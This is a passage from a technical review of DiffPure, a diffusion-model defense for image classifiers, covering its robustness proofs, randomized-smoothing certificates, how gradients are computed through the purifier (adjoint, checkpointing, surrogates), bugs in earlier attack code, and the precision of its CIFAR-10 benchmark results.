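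The score term is harder to estimate because $C_s$ has to hold at every time from 0 to $t^*$. A network that recovered the added noise completely would output a score of length about $\sqrt d/\sqrt{1-\alpha(t)}$. This is 172 at $t=0.1$, which adds at least 19 to the bound. At $t=0.001$, near the end of the denoising, it would be almost 5,300. A $C_s$ large enough to cover that length would raise the score term to about 580, while two CIFAR-10 images can be at most 111 apart. Real networks recover only part of such faint noise, so the true constant is probably lower, but the bound still depends heavily on its value.

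The assumed bound can't hold everywhere, because the exact score at a noisy point far outside the range of natural images grows without limit as the point moves farther from them. A bound over only the region that images reach is more reasonable. *DensePure* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) makes the milder assumption that the network's output grows at most in proportion to its input.

The proof also contains a small error. It integrates the linear part of the reverse equation separately from the score, although the linear part amplifies what the score has already added. Accounting for this growth replaces $\gamma C_s$ with $(e^{\gamma}-1)C_s$, which is only 3% larger at $t^*=0.1$.

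A more serious limitation is that the proof never uses the fact that the network removes noise. It splits the result into parts and adds up their lengths, so the score network appears only as another possible source of distance from $x$. The bound would hold equally for an untrained network with small outputs. It is smallest at $t^*=0$, where DiffPure does nothing and the bound equals $\|\epsilon_a\|$, so it can limit the damage from purification but can't show a benefit.

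Nie and colleagues combine the two theorems to argue for a "sweet spot" between too little noise and too much. Such a value of $t^*$ may well exist, and they look for it in their experiments. The theorems don't determine it, though, because one supports making $t^*$ as large as possible and the other supports setting it to zero.

*Classifier Guidance Enhances Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification by Preserving Predictive Information* (2024) draws a different conclusion from a similar bound. In its analysis, the noising step doubles the noise term, which increases the possible distance between the purified image and the input. The paper therefore drops the noising step, runs only the reverse equation, and reports better robustness this way.

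Distance to the clean image is a poor guide to robustness. Yuezhang and Wei measured it before and after purification, using PGD attacks on CIFAR-10 at $\ell_\infty$ 8/255. The average $\ell_2$ distance rose from 1.08 to 3.64 on the 0–1 scale with the usual random denoising, and to 2.81 with deterministic denoising. A measure of visual similarity to the clean image also fell. If a purifier improves robustness, it must therefore do so by some means other than bringing the attacked image closer to the original.

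Yuezhang and Wei suggest that DiffPure compresses the space around an image. They took many slightly different versions of the same picture and purified them all using identical random noise. The average distance of the versions from their centre fell from 1.00 to 0.24, so most of the differences between them disappeared. When the noise varied from run to run, the average distance grew to 3.28. Compression is closer to what a defense needs than either theorem, because it concerns how a change to the input affects the output. But the measurement is an average over many small changes, and an attacker looks for an unusual change that purification doesn't shrink. Yuezhang and Wei also find that the denoising mostly preserves changes that lead from one natural-looking image to another.

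### What a perfect score network would do

Xiao and colleagues work out which images the reverse process would produce if the score were exact. Start it at time $t$ from the scaled input $\sqrt{\alpha(t)}\,x_a$, with no noise added first. The density of the result is

$$\Pr(\hat x_0=x)\;\propto\;p(x)\,\exp\!\Big(-\frac{\|x-x_a\|^2}{2\sigma_t^2}\Big),\qquad \sigma_t^2=\frac{1-\alpha(t)}{\alpha(t)}$$

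The exact reverse process has the same joint distribution as the forward one. By Bayes' rule, the probability of ending at $x$ is therefore proportional to the probability of $x$ as a natural image times the probability that adding noise to $x$ would produce the noisy image the reverse process started from. An output is likely only if it is both a plausible image and close to the input.

DiffPure adds noise before it denoises, so its bell curve is centred on $x_a$ plus that noise. At $t^*=0.1$, $\sigma_t$ is 0.34 and the centre is typically about 19 away from $x_a$, more than five times the length of the largest perturbation.

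To find out when purification would succeed, Xiao and colleagues consider a simplified purifier that always returns the most probable image instead of a random draw. For it to prefer the clean image $x_0$ to an image $x'$ with a different label, the attacked image must satisfy

$$(x_a-x_0)\cdot(x'-x_0)<\sigma_t^2\log\frac{p(x_0)}{p(x')}+\tfrac12\|x'-x_0\|^2$$

If the two images are equally probable, the attacker has to move more than halfway from $x_0$ to $x'$. A perturbation of length 3.48 could then succeed only if an image with another label lay within 6.96 of $x_0$, an average difference of 16 levels per colour value. Few photographs are likely to have such a neighbour, so this would be reassuring.

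However, the probabilities are not equal, and in 3,072 dimensions they can differ enormously. Suppose $x'$ is more probable by 0.1 units of log density per colour value, or 307 in total. At $t^*=0.1$ the density term then subtracts 36 from the right-hand side, while a distance of 6.96 adds only 24, so the purifier would return $x'$ even without an attack. Xiao and colleagues therefore state that purification recovers the clean image with high probability if the clean image's density is high enough. Nobody has checked whether individual photographs meet this condition.

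These results also depend on an accurate score. To cover a learned network, Xiao and colleagues equate the KL divergence between the exact and learned outputs with the network's score-matching loss, which is its average squared error weighted over the noise levels. If the loss is zero, the two distributions agree. But the loss is averaged over noisy versions of natural images, while an attacker chooses the starting image. Their proof starts with an average over paths from the attacked image, then replaces it with an average over noisy natural images without explanation. A network can have a small loss and still be badly wrong on the few inputs an attacker would look for. *LoRID* likewise criticizes earlier theory of score-based purification for assuming a perfectly learned score.

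*ADBM* (2024) retrains the diffusion model to turn noisy attacked images back into clean ones. The paper proves that if the training loss reached zero, a single denoising step would remove the perturbation completely, and it points out that no comparably strong guarantee can be derived for DiffPure. ADBM's guarantee is also conditional, because it requires zero loss, which no real network reaches.

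### Gradients through the denoiser

In *DiffBreak*, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) challenge the assumption that the score is correct. They argue that the score network is itself a neural network, with flaws that an ordinary gradient attack on the whole system exploits. Earlier work often treated the purifier as a fixed filter that an attacker has to get past.

The theorem concerns an attacker who repeatedly changes the input $x$ using gradients averaged over $N$ random purifications. In this formulation, the attack optimizes the entire denoising process by adjusting the score network's parameters at each step, written $\theta^t_x$, to make misclassification as likely as possible. The network's actual weights stay fixed, and the subscript $x$ means only that the network behaves differently on different inputs.

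The proof has three steps. Write $Q(x)$ for the probability of a wrong label, averaged over all the random paths the denoising can take:

$$Q(x)=\int \Pr(\text{wrong}\mid \hat x(0))\;p(\text{path}\mid x)\;d(\text{path})$$

The classifier's response to a given purified image doesn't depend on $x$, so in this form the attacker can raise $Q$ only by making some paths more likely than others. Next, the proof rewrites the same average in terms of the random noise that generates each path. Since this noise is independent of $x$, the gradient can move inside the average:

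$$\nabla_x Q(x)=-\,\mathbb E_{\text{noise}}\big[\nabla_x M_y(\hat x(0))\big]$$

Here $M_y$ is the probability that the classifier assigns to the true label. By the central limit theorem, the average of $N$ backpropagated gradients approaches this value, with an error variance proportional to $1/N$.

The theory shows that expectation over transformation (EOT) with exact gradients optimizes the right objective. An attack used to test DiffPure therefore needs no special loss for the intermediate steps and no rule for keeping the denoising on a plausible path, because the gradient already accounts for how a change in $x$ alters the distribution of purified images.

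The theory does not establish that the attack succeeds. The proof would also hold for a purifier that turned every input into the same grey square, in which case the gradient would be zero and the attacker could not change the output. Experiments are needed to determine how large the gradient is and whether following it leads to a misclassified image within the perturbation limit. Kassis and colleagues report very low robust accuracy in their experiments, and the case against DiffPure rests on those measurements.

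Nor does the proof use any error in the score network. With an exact score, the density from *DensePure* still depends on the input, and differentiating it gives

$$\nabla_c\Pr(\text{wrong})=\frac{1}{\sigma_t^2}\,\mathrm{Cov}\big(\hat x_0,\ \mathbf 1[\text{wrong}]\big)$$

where $c$ is the centre of the bell curve and $\mathbf 1[\text{wrong}]$ equals 1 for a misclassified output and 0 otherwise. The gradient points from the average purified image toward the average misclassified one. An attacker can follow it even when every output is a perfectly natural image. Flaws in the score network may make the attack easier, but the theorem doesn't separate their effect from this one.

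### What a guarantee would need

Xiao and colleagues state that DiffPure has "no provable guarantee" of robustness. Three of them, Chaowei Xiao, Weili Nie and Anima Anandkumar, also co-wrote the DiffPure paper.

Diffusion models can be part of a defense that does have one. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, used them for randomized smoothing a month after DiffPure appeared. Randomized smoothing adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to many copies of an image, classifies each copy, and returns the most common label. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that this label cannot change under any perturbation with an $\ell_2$ length below

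$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

where $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the probabilities of the two most common labels and $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution of a standard Gaussian. If $\sigma=0.25$ and the top label wins by 90% to 10%, the certified radius is 0.32. The result requires no assumption about the classifier or the attack.

The reason it works is the comparison of two Gaussian clouds from earlier. A perturbation of length $r$ shifts the cloud of noisy copies by $r/\sigma$ standard deviations. If the classifier was right on a share $p$ of the copies, it must still be right on at least

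$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p)-r/\sigma\big)$$

of them after the shift. When the clouds overlap heavily, this leaves most of the votes in place.

An ordinary classifier does badly on noisy images, so Carlini and colleagues put a diffusion model in front of it. They find the diffusion time that matches the noise, using $\sigma^2=(1-\alpha)/\alpha$, scale the noisy image by $\sqrt\alpha$, and run the diffusion model once to estimate the clean image. As in DiffPure, both models already exist and need no retraining.

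They call the network only once, both to save time and because this preserves the label better than full random denoising. Each reverse step adds fresh noise, which destroys information about the original image, and the network may replace it with convincing details from another class. A deterministic sampler with many steps did better still, raising a WideResNet's accuracy on denoised CIFAR-10 images from 81.3% to 85.0% at $\sigma=0.25$.

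Xiao and colleagues kept the random denoising but repeated it 40 times for each noisy copy, with ten steps each time, and took a majority vote. Taking more steps raised certified accuracy with the vote but lowered it without. The table shows the share of images that each method classifies correctly and certifies at a given $\ell_2$ radius, measured on the 0–1 scale.

| $\ell_2$ radius | CIFAR-10, Carlini and colleagues | CIFAR-10, Xiao and colleagues | ImageNet, Carlini and colleagues | ImageNet, Xiao and colleagues |
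|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 76.7% | 76.6% | – | – |
| 0.5 | 63.0% | 64.6% | 71.1% | 77.8% |
| 0.75 | 45.3% | 50.4% | – | – |
| 1.0 | 32.1% | 37.4% | 54.3% | 67.0% |
| 2.0 | – | – | 29.5% | 42.2% |
| 3.0 | – | – | 13.1% | 25.8% |

Each figure is the best result from three noise levels. A better attack can't lower these figures, though it could lower robust accuracy measured under attack. There is still a small chance that a certificate is wrong, because $p_A$ can't be computed exactly and has to be estimated from samples.

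That estimate takes a lot of computation. Carlini and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies of each CIFAR-10 image and 10,000 of each ImageNet image. Their system processed 825 small images per second on an A100 GPU, so one CIFAR-10 certificate took about two minutes, and certifying the whole test set at one noise level would take 14 days. Xiao and colleagues' version needs 400 network calls for each noisy copy instead of one.

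The radii are also small compared with the usual $\ell_\infty$ limits. A perturbation of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 can have an $\ell_2$ length of 1.74, while the largest radius in the table for that dataset is 1.0. On a 224 by 224 ImageNet image, a perturbation of 4/255 can reach 6.1, while the largest radius is 3.0. Kassis and colleagues leave certified defenses out of their study because the guarantees cover only small $\ell_2$ perturbations and computing them takes thousands of samples per image.

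A single run of DiffPure is very similar to one vote in randomized smoothing. It adds Gaussian noise, denoises the image and classifies the result. The smoothing theorem allows any denoiser, including a random one with 100 steps, so someone could certify a majority vote over many DiffPure runs. With 100,000 runs, this would take ten million network calls per image. At the 10.56 seconds that Nie and colleagues measured for one purification, those runs would take 12 days, although batching the copies would shorten this.

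DiffPure's noise is too weak to certify robustness under its main threat model. At $t^*=0.1$, the noise corresponds to $\sigma=0.17$ on the 0–1 scale. Even if all 100,000 runs gave the same label, the certified radius at 99.9% confidence would be about 0.65, well short of the 1.74 required. In the $\ell_2$ setting, where $t^*=0.075$ and the perturbation limit is 0.5, the largest possible radius is 0.49, just below the limit.

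As deployed, DiffPure purifies an image once and returns the resulting label, so there is no vote to certify. The smoothing argument still guarantees a minimum chance that this label is correct. For an image that DiffPure classifies correctly 99.9% of the time without an attack, that minimum is 21% under the $\ell_2$ limit of 0.5 and less than one in a trillion under the $\ell_\infty$ limit of 8/255. The real chance can be much higher, because the guarantee has to cover the worst possible classifier with the same 99.9% success rate on the unattacked image.

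## Computing gradients through the purifier

Randomized smoothing guarantees very little at the perturbation limits used to test DiffPure, so the evidence for DiffPure's robustness is mainly that attacks on it have failed. Most of these attacks use gradients, and an attack with a badly computed gradient can fail even against a weak defense.

The attacker controls the incoming image $x_a$, but the classifier sees only the purified image $\hat x(0)$. A fair test therefore needs the gradient of the loss $L$ with respect to $x_a$, through the classifier, every denoising step and the noising step. For one fixed set of random draws, the purifier is an ordinary function, and the chain rule gives

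$$\nabla_{x_a}L=\sqrt{\alpha(t^*)}\;J_1^\top J_2^\top\cdots J_N^\top\,\nabla_{\hat x(0)}L$$

Here $N$ is the number of denoising steps, and $J_k$ is the Jacobian of step $k$, a matrix that records how each output value changes with each input value. EOT averages this product over several sets of draws.

### Why memory runs out

Backpropagation works through the product from right to left, starting at the classifier. Multiplying by $J_k^\top$ requires the score network's intermediate results from step $k$. The forward run produces these in the opposite order, so ordinary software stores them all until the backward pass, and memory use grows in proportion to the number of steps. Kang, Song and Li (2023), in *DiffAttack*, tried ordinary backpropagation through a diffusion purifier with batches of 16 CIFAR-10 images. On an RTX A6000, a large workstation GPU, they could not reach 30 steps.

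Earlier groups avoided the memory problem by using black-box attacks or approximate gradients such as BPDA, which replaces every $J_k$ with the identity matrix. These workarounds were unnecessary for some purifiers. Nie and colleagues say Yoon and colleagues' method has the memory problem, but it takes at most eight steps, and Lee and Kim later backpropagated through all of them directly. DiffPure takes 100 steps, so it needed a different approach.

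### The adjoint equation

Nie and colleagues chose the adjoint method, which Li, Wong and colleagues had extended from ordinary to stochastic differential equations in *Scalable Gradients for Stochastic Differential Equations* (2020).

Let $a(t)=\partial L/\partial x(t)$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the partly denoised image at time $t$. A denoising step of length $h$ is

$$x(t-h)=x(t)-h\,f_{\text{rev}}(x(t),t)+\text{noise}$$

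The noise does not depend on $x(t)$, so it drops out of the derivative. By the chain rule,

$$a(t)=\Big(I-h\,\frac{\partial f_{\text{rev}}}{\partial x}\Big)^{\!\top}a(t-h)$$

Subtracting $a(t-h)$ from both sides, dividing by $h$ and letting $h$ shrink to zero gives the adjoint equation:

$$\frac{da}{dt}=-\Big(\frac{\partial f_{\text{rev}}}{\partial x}\Big)^{\!\top}a,\qquad a(0)=\frac{\partial L}{\partial\hat x(0)}$$

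The starting value comes from ordinary backpropagation through the classifier. Solving the equation from 0 up to $t^*$ gives the gradient at the noisy image. Multiplying by $\sqrt{\alpha(t^*)}$, which is 0.947 at $t^*=0.1$, then gives the gradient at $x_a$.

With DiffPure's drift, the equation becomes

$$\frac{da}{dt}=\tfrac12\beta(t)\Big[a+2\Big(\frac{\partial s_\theta}{\partial x}\Big)^{\!\top}a\Big]$$

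One backward pass through a single network call computes the last product, so the solver never has to build the full 3,072 × 3,072 matrix.

The equation also requires the image $x(t)$ at every time, which the forward run does not store. The adjoint method reconstructs it by running the denoising backwards from the purified image, subtracting the same noise that the forward run added. Li and colleagues provide a memory-efficient way to recover that noise and conditions under which the numerical solutions converge. The solver updates $x$ and $a$ together and stores only their current values, so memory use does not grow with the number of steps. Nie and colleagues used the function `adjoint_sdeint` from the TorchSDE library, with the Euler–Maruyama method and a fixed step of 0.001 in both directions.

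Proposition 3.3 in the DiffPure paper omits a minus sign from the equation for the gradient. The proof first rewrites the reverse equation so that time runs forward, with drift $f_{\text{fwd}}=-f_{\text{rev}}$. When it later substitutes back, the sign is correct in the line for the image but missing from the line for the gradient.

A short calculation confirms the minus sign. A small change $\delta x$ to the image at time $t$ changes the loss by $a\cdot\delta x$, which must be the same at every point along the run. Since $\delta x$ changes at the rate $(\partial f_{\text{rev}}/\partial x)\,\delta x$, $a$ must change in the opposite way to keep the product constant. *Continuous-Time Machine Learning* (2026), a review of such methods, includes the minus in the adjoint equation, but Du, Hill and Cai (2026) repeat the version without it in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework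 for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*.

### A check with a known answer

Nie and colleagues tested the method on one-dimensional data, where each "image" is a single number from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance $\sigma_0^2$. The noisy data are then Gaussian too, with variance $\sigma_t^2=1-(1-\sigma_0^2)\alpha(t)$, and the exact score is $-x/\sigma_t^2$. The gradient of the purified number with respect to the noisy one also has an exact formula:

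$$\frac{d\hat x(0)}{dx(t^*)}=\sqrt{\alpha(t^*)}\;\frac{\sigma_0^2}{\sigma_{t^*}^2}$$

For a variance of 0.1 and $t^*=0.1$, this is $0.0947/0.1933\approx0.49$. Denoising roughly halves any difference between two noisy inputs that receive the same random draws.

In this example the adjoint equation is

$$\frac{da}{dt}=-\beta(t)\Big(\frac{1}{\sigma_t^2}-\frac12\Big)a$$

Starting from $a(0)=1$, its solution at $t^*$ is exactly the formula above. With the sign as printed, the solution would be the reciprocal, 2.04.

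Nie and colleagues measured the numerical error for five variances from 0.01 to 1, and it fell steadily as the steps got shorter. With the wrong sign, the error would have levelled off far from zero, so the mistake is almost certainly only in the paper's text.

The table compares three gradients for a variance of 0.1. These calculations are not in Nie and colleagues' paper.

| Step size | Exact gradient of the continuous equation | Adjoint equation, solved in Euler steps | Backpropagation through the solver's own steps |
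|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.490 | 0.498 | 0.454 |
| 0.001 | 0.490 | 0.490 | 0.486 |

The last column is the exact gradient of the computation that DiffPure runs. DiffPure approximates the continuous equation with 100 finite steps, and the classifier receives the result. Backpropagation uses the slope of the drift at the start of each denoising step, while the adjoint solver approximates a different equation and uses the slope at the end of the step. The two gradients converge as the steps get shorter, but they differ at any fixed step size.

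The formula gives a gradient of 0.95 for a variance of 1 and 0.08 for a variance of 0.01. The purifier therefore passes on changes in directions where the data vary a lot and suppresses changes where they hardly vary. BPDA uses a gradient of 1 in both cases, so much of its perturbation goes into changes that the purifier removes.

### Why a deep network is harder

The most delicate part of the adjoint method is reconstructing $x(t)$, which the Gaussian example doesn't test. The drift in that example has the same slope for every $x$, so the solver gets the right slope even if it reconstructs $x(t)$ badly. The Jacobian of a real score network depends on the image, so errors in the reconstructed image cause errors in the gradient.

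The reconstruction is never exact. A denoising step uses the drift at $x(t)$, but the backward step that should undo it uses the drift at $x(t-h)$, which leaves an error of

$$h\big[f_{\text{rev}}(x(t-h),t-h)-f_{\text{rev}}(x(t),t)\big]$$

Later steps can magnify this error, because denoising shrinks differences between images and running it backwards enlarges them. In the Gaussian example with a variance of 0.01, the smallest that Nie and colleagues tried, an error made at the start of the backward run would grow about twelvefold by the end. Natural images probably vary even less in many directions.

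Gradient errors also affect an attack differently in many dimensions. PGD under an $\ell_\infty$ limit uses only the sign of each gradient component. In one dimension, an error of several percent doesn't change the sign, so it has no effect on the attack. With 3,072 components, many of them close to zero, moderate errors can flip a large number of signs.

Lee and Kim tested this on a version of DiffPure short enough for ordinary backpropagation. They replaced the stochastic denoising with its deterministic counterpart and took ten steps of 0.01. On 512 CIFAR-10 images at $\ell_\infty$ 8/255, robust accuracy under PGD with EOT was 70.5% with adjoint gradients and 36.0% with backpropagation at the same step size. These steps are ten times as long as DiffPure's, so the adjoint error may be larger here than in the original evaluation. But DiffPure itself also looked much less robust when they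 replaced the adjoint.

They found the same problem outside diffusion models, in SODEF, a defense that adds a differential equation to a classifier. The underlying classifier had 53.7% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. Adding SODEF raised measured accuracy to 57.8% when the attack used adjoint gradients, but lowered it to 49.3% when the attack used backpropagation.

Nobody has established how much of the adjoint's weakness comes from step size. When Nie and colleagues made the steps ten times shorter, robust accuracy barely changed. If step size were the main problem, shorter steps should have given a more accurate gradient and a noticeably stronger attack. Errors elsewhere in the implementation may have contributed.

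### A shorter run as a stand-in

Lee and Kim instead approximated the full stochastic purifier with a surrogate process that removes the same total amount of noise in fewer, larger steps. For the attack, they lengthened the denoising step from 0.001 to 0.005, which reduced the number of network calls from 100 to 20, and used ordinary backpropagation. They then evaluated the resulting images on the full 100-step purifier.

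The gradient is exact for the shorter purifier and approximate for the real one. It is less useful when the two respond differently to a change in the input, and they differ more as the steps get longer. DiffPure's measured robust accuracy was 3 points higher when the attack used steps of 0.01 than when it used steps of 0.005, and 16 points higher than that baseline with steps of 0.025. Lee and Kim recommend backpropagating through the full process when memory allows, and otherwise using the surrogate instead of the adjoint.

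Kassis and colleagues compared the surrogate with exact gradients on 256 CIFAR-10 images, counting an image as broken if most of ten purifications led to a wrong label. Exact gradients lowered robust accuracy by 4.3 points more than the surrogate did, or 11 images. The surrogate seems to be a good approximation, though it slightly overstates DiffPure's robustness.

### Storing images and recomputing the rest

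Checkpointing gives the exact gradient of the steps the solver takes. It first runs the purifier normally and saves only the image at each step. Then, working backwards from the classifier, it loads each step's saved image, reruns the score network with its intermediate results in memory, multiplies the gradient by $J_k^\top$, and discards those results. Memory therefore holds the intermediate results of only one network call at a time.

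The saved images take up little space. A CIFAR-10 image in the usual 32-bit format needs 12 kilobytes, so all 100 steps fit in about 1.2 megabytes. Checkpointing also takes about as much computation as the adjoint method, because both run the score network a second time at every step. The adjoint method's only advantage is that it doesn't store the images, but it reconstructs them imperfectly. *Continuous-Time Machine Learning* also favours differentiating the discrete steps with checkpointing in most practical settings.

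Kang and colleagues describe their work as the first to use this kind of recomputation in attacks on diffusion purifiers. Their memory use stayed nearly constant up to 1,000 steps. However, according to Kassis and colleagues and Du and colleagues, Kang's group still used the adjoint method for DiffPure itself and applied the new algorithm only to purifiers with discrete steps.

Du and colleagues also object that Kang and colleagues' algorithm is not a full-gradient method, because the attack adds a second loss that pushes the denoised images away from the noisy ones at intermediate steps. But this objection concerns the choice of loss, and the recomputation uses the chain rule to compute the exact gradient of whichever loss the attacker chooses.

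Kang and colleagues added that second loss because they expected gradients to vanish or explode across thousands of network layers. Checkpointing would not prevent this, since it computes the true gradient, however small or large. But a long chain doesn't necessarily have this problem, because each denoising step changes the image only slightly, so its Jacobian can stay close to the identity. In the Gaussian example, the gradient is still 0.49 after 100 steps.

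### Faults in earlier code

Kassis and colleagues examined how earlier groups had implemented gradients for diffusion purifiers and found several faults, not all of which affect DiffPure.

Using too few EOT samples makes the gradient noisy for any random purifier, including DiffPure. Kassis and colleagues took one CIFAR-10 image, estimated its gradient 20 times at each sample size, and measured the spread of the estimates. The spread fell sharply as they added samples and levelled off at around 64. Earlier work had typically used 10 to 20. Random error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so going from 10 samples to 64 reduces it by a factor of about 2.5. Using fewer samples is more a loss of precision than a mistake, and Kassis and colleagues used ten themselves in some of their main tests.

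Another fault is a mismatch in the times passed to the score network. TorchSDE converts the starting time to PyTorch's number format, while checkpointing code may continue with ordinary Python numbers. The two round differently, so the recomputed step uses a slightly different time from the original. On one CIFAR-10 image with DiffPure's settings, Kassis and colleagues measured a relative gradient error above 90% from $t^*=0.03$ onward and of about 100% at $t^*=0.1$.

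Kassis and colleagues conclude that the faulty gradient was almost at right angles to the correct one. But two gradients of equal length at right angles would give an error of 141%, and an error of 100% would also arise if the faulty gradient were close to zero. The size of the effect is also surprising, because a tiny change in time should barely affect the score network's output. The rounding may sometimes cause a larger change, such as an extra or missing step. They say only that several earlier implementations "likely" used TorchSDE, so it isn't clear how many published results this fault affected.

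The remaining fault relevant to DiffPure is in the code for DiffHammer, a 2024 attack on diffusion purifiers. Its developers meant to use the surrogate process, but their code ran the purifier with short steps and then computed gradients for long steps at the images it had saved. The resulting gradients were correct for neither process, and Kassis and colleagues found that their relative error was about 100% at DiffHammer's own settings.

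In plain DiffPure, the gradient is unaffected if recomputation uses different random noise. The noise is added at each step, so it drops out of the derivative, and the saved images already contain its effects. Reproducing the noise matters for the adjoint method, which has no saved images, and for purifiers whose guidance is random. Kassis and colleagues also found that NVIDIA's software sometimes used a different routine for the same calculation during recomputation, but this changed DiffPure's gradient by less than 0.01%.

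DiffPure has no guidance, so missing guidance gradients do not affect it either. GDMP's guidance makes every denoising step depend on the attacked image, and earlier code left these contributions out of the gradient. For one image at GDMP's usual noise level, Kassis and colleagues measured an error more than 10,000 times the size of the correct gradient. MimicDiffusion, a later purifier, starts from pure noise and depends on the input only through guidance, so leaving out the guidance contributions removes the entire gradient.

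Kassis and colleagues' replacement, DiffGrad, records the noise, uses the same number format throughout, and includes the guidance terms. They verified it by checking that every recomputed image exactly matched the one from the forward run. This is a strong test because standard software can differentiate the recomputed steps correctly if they are identical to the forward steps.

### MEFA

Du and colleagues built a separate checkpointing system, MEFA, for diffusion models and the older energy-based purifiers. It keeps the saved images and noise in the computer's main memory, so the GPU only has to hold one step at a time. Its gradients matched those from ordinary backpropagation to within about one part in a million. On an energy-based purifier, MEFA doubled the running time but kept GPU memory use constant, while ordinary backpropagation ran out of memory beyond 150 steps.

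This made it possible to test Hill and colleagues' 2020 purifier with gradients through all 1,500 of its steps. Hill is also a co-author of the MEFA paper. Each Langevin step contains the gradient of the energy, so differentiating the step requires second derivatives. The original network used an activation function made of straight lines, whose second derivative is zero almost everywhere. Each step therefore has the same gradient as a plain copy of its input, and the full gradient is no better for the attacker than BPDA.

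Du and colleagues therefore trained a version with a smooth activation function. On 510 CIFAR-10 images at $\ell_\infty$ 8/255, with predictions averaged over 50 purifications, its robust accuracy was 49.8% against BPDA with EOT and 6.1% against PGD with full gradients. BPDA can thus greatly overstate the robustness of a long purifier, although the 6.1% applies to the smoothed network, not the original. DiffPure avoids this difficulty because its score network outputs the score directly and already uses a smooth activation function.

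MEFA also separates attacking from scoring. It saves the final attacked images so researchers can purify them repeatedly without rerunning the attack. For the energy-based purifier, scoring an image this way took 27 seconds, compared with 13 minutes for the standard evaluation.

Computing exact gradients with checkpointing was no slower than using the adjoint method. On the same hardware, Du and colleagues needed about 18 minutes per image to attack DiffPure with checkpointing, 23 minutes with the adjoint method and 4 minutes with the surrogate. A full experiment on DiffPure still took nine days, because 510 images, 100 attack steps and 20 EOT samples require about 100 million denoising steps, and checkpointing runs each of them twice.

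## The authors' benchmark results

In 2022, Nie and colleagues reported a robust accuracy of 70.64% on CIFAR-10 at $\ell_\infty$ 8/255. On the same images, the best adversarially trained network of the same size reached 65.24% without extra training data. DiffPure also led on ImageNet, against unfamiliar kinds of attack, and in comparisons with other purifiers, but it only tied with adversarial training under the $\ell_2$ limit. Most of the white-box attacks in the evaluation used adjoint gradients. Later attacks by Lee and Kim and by Kang and colleagues lowered the 70.64% to about 47%.

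### Protocol

Nie and colleagues compared DiffPure with adversarially trained models from RobustBench, a public benchmark that ranks defenses by their robust accuracy under AutoAttack. DiffPure was ineligible for the ranking because it is randomized. Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) explain in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* that RobustBench excludes such models, among others, to keep its standardized scores accurate. Nie and colleagues therefore ran the benchmark's code on DiffPure themselves, with the default settings, and retested most of the other models on the same images.

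DiffPure's authors used both versions of AutoAttack. The standard version runs four attacks, while the version for random defenses runs only two, both forms of PGD, and was used with an EOT of 20. Using both matters because the standard version can fail against a randomized defense. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) describes this happening with a different defense, where AutoAttack gave only an easily missed warning to switch versions.

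In a few cases the standard version gave DiffPure the lower score, possibly because it makes more attempts on each image, which gives the random purifier more chances to make a mistake. Nie and colleagues therefore ran both versions and reported the lower total. The 70.64% came from the random version. A stricter rule would count an image as broken if either version broke it.

Nie and colleagues chose 20 EOT samples after testing how the number of samples affected the attacks. Robust accuracy levelled off at 5 samples for $\ell_\infty$ attacks and at 20 for StAdv, which warps the image, and it hardly changed with the number of samples for $\ell_2$ attacks. This suggests that random noise in the gradient was no longer weakening the attacks at 20 samples. Errors that are the same in every sample could still have weakened them, because averaging doesn't remove those errors.

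The attacks used adjoint gradients, and DiffPure purified each image once per prediction, with no majority vote. Because the evaluation took a long time to run, Nie and colleagues measured robust accuracy on a fixed set of 512 randomly chosen test images.

### How precise a score from 512 images is

If a defense has a true robust accuracy of 70%, its score on 512 random images has a standard error of

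$$\sqrt{\frac{0.7\times0.3}{512}}\approx0.020$$

or 2 percentage points. A 95% interval around 70.64% runs from about 66.7% to 74.6%.

Nie and colleagues report a much smaller spread, ±0.39. According to their code instructions, they ran the attack three times on the same images with different random seeds and averaged the results. The average of 70.64% is 1,085 correct predictions out of 1,536 (three runs of 512). The spread therefore includes the randomness of the attack and the purifier, but not the randomness of which images they drew.

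Comparing two defenses on the same images removes some of that luck, since images that both get right or both get wrong don't affect the difference. Let $d$ be the share of images on which the two disagree and $\Delta$ the difference in their scores. The standard error of the difference is then

$$\sqrt{\frac{d-\Delta^2}{512}}$$

DiffPure's lead of 5.4 points amounts to about 28 images. The standard error of that lead depends on how often the two defenses disagree, which Nie and colleagues don't report. If the defenses disagreed on 20% of the images, the standard error would be 2.0 points and the lead would be fairly solid. If their successes were unrelated, they would disagree on about 44%, and the standard error would be 2.9 points, a little over half the lead.

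The authors checked whether the 512 images were representative by comparing the competing methods' scores on them with the RobustBench scores for the whole test set. They say that the gaps are below 1.5 points for most of these methods and that the order of the methods is unchanged. Both statements are a little generous. For $\ell_\infty$ attacks on CIFAR-10, five of the eleven gaps are larger than 1.5 points, and the largest is 3.0. Among networks of the same size, three pairs of methods with neighbouring ranks change places across the CIFAR-10 tables.

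Ten of the eleven $\ell_\infty$ rivals scored higher on the sample than on the whole test set, by 1.2 points on average across all eleven. So did all four ImageNet rivals that Nie and colleagues retested, by 1.6 points on average. The $\ell_2$ scores show no such tendency. The sample seems to have been slightly easy for networks trained against $\ell_\infty$ attacks, and it may have been easy for DiffPure too. The right comparison for DiffPure's 70.64% is therefore the 65.24% on the shared images, not the 63.44% that RobustBench lists for its strongest rival.

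Nie and colleagues say they measured standard accuracy on the whole test set, but at least one of those figures probably comes from fewer images. On 10,000 images, the purifier's randomness could change standard accuracy by only about 0.3 points from run to run, but the spread for DiffPure with a WideResNet-70-16 is 0.97.

### CIFAR-10

The table gives standard accuracy first and robust accuracy second. "Extra data" means real images from outside the CIFAR-10 training set. DiffPure used none.

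| Limit and classifier | DiffPure | Best adversarial training, no extra data | Best adversarial training, extra data |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_\infty$ 8/255, WideResNet-28-10 | 89.02 ± 0.21 / 70.64 ± 0.39 | 87.50 / 65.24 | 89.48 / 62.70 |
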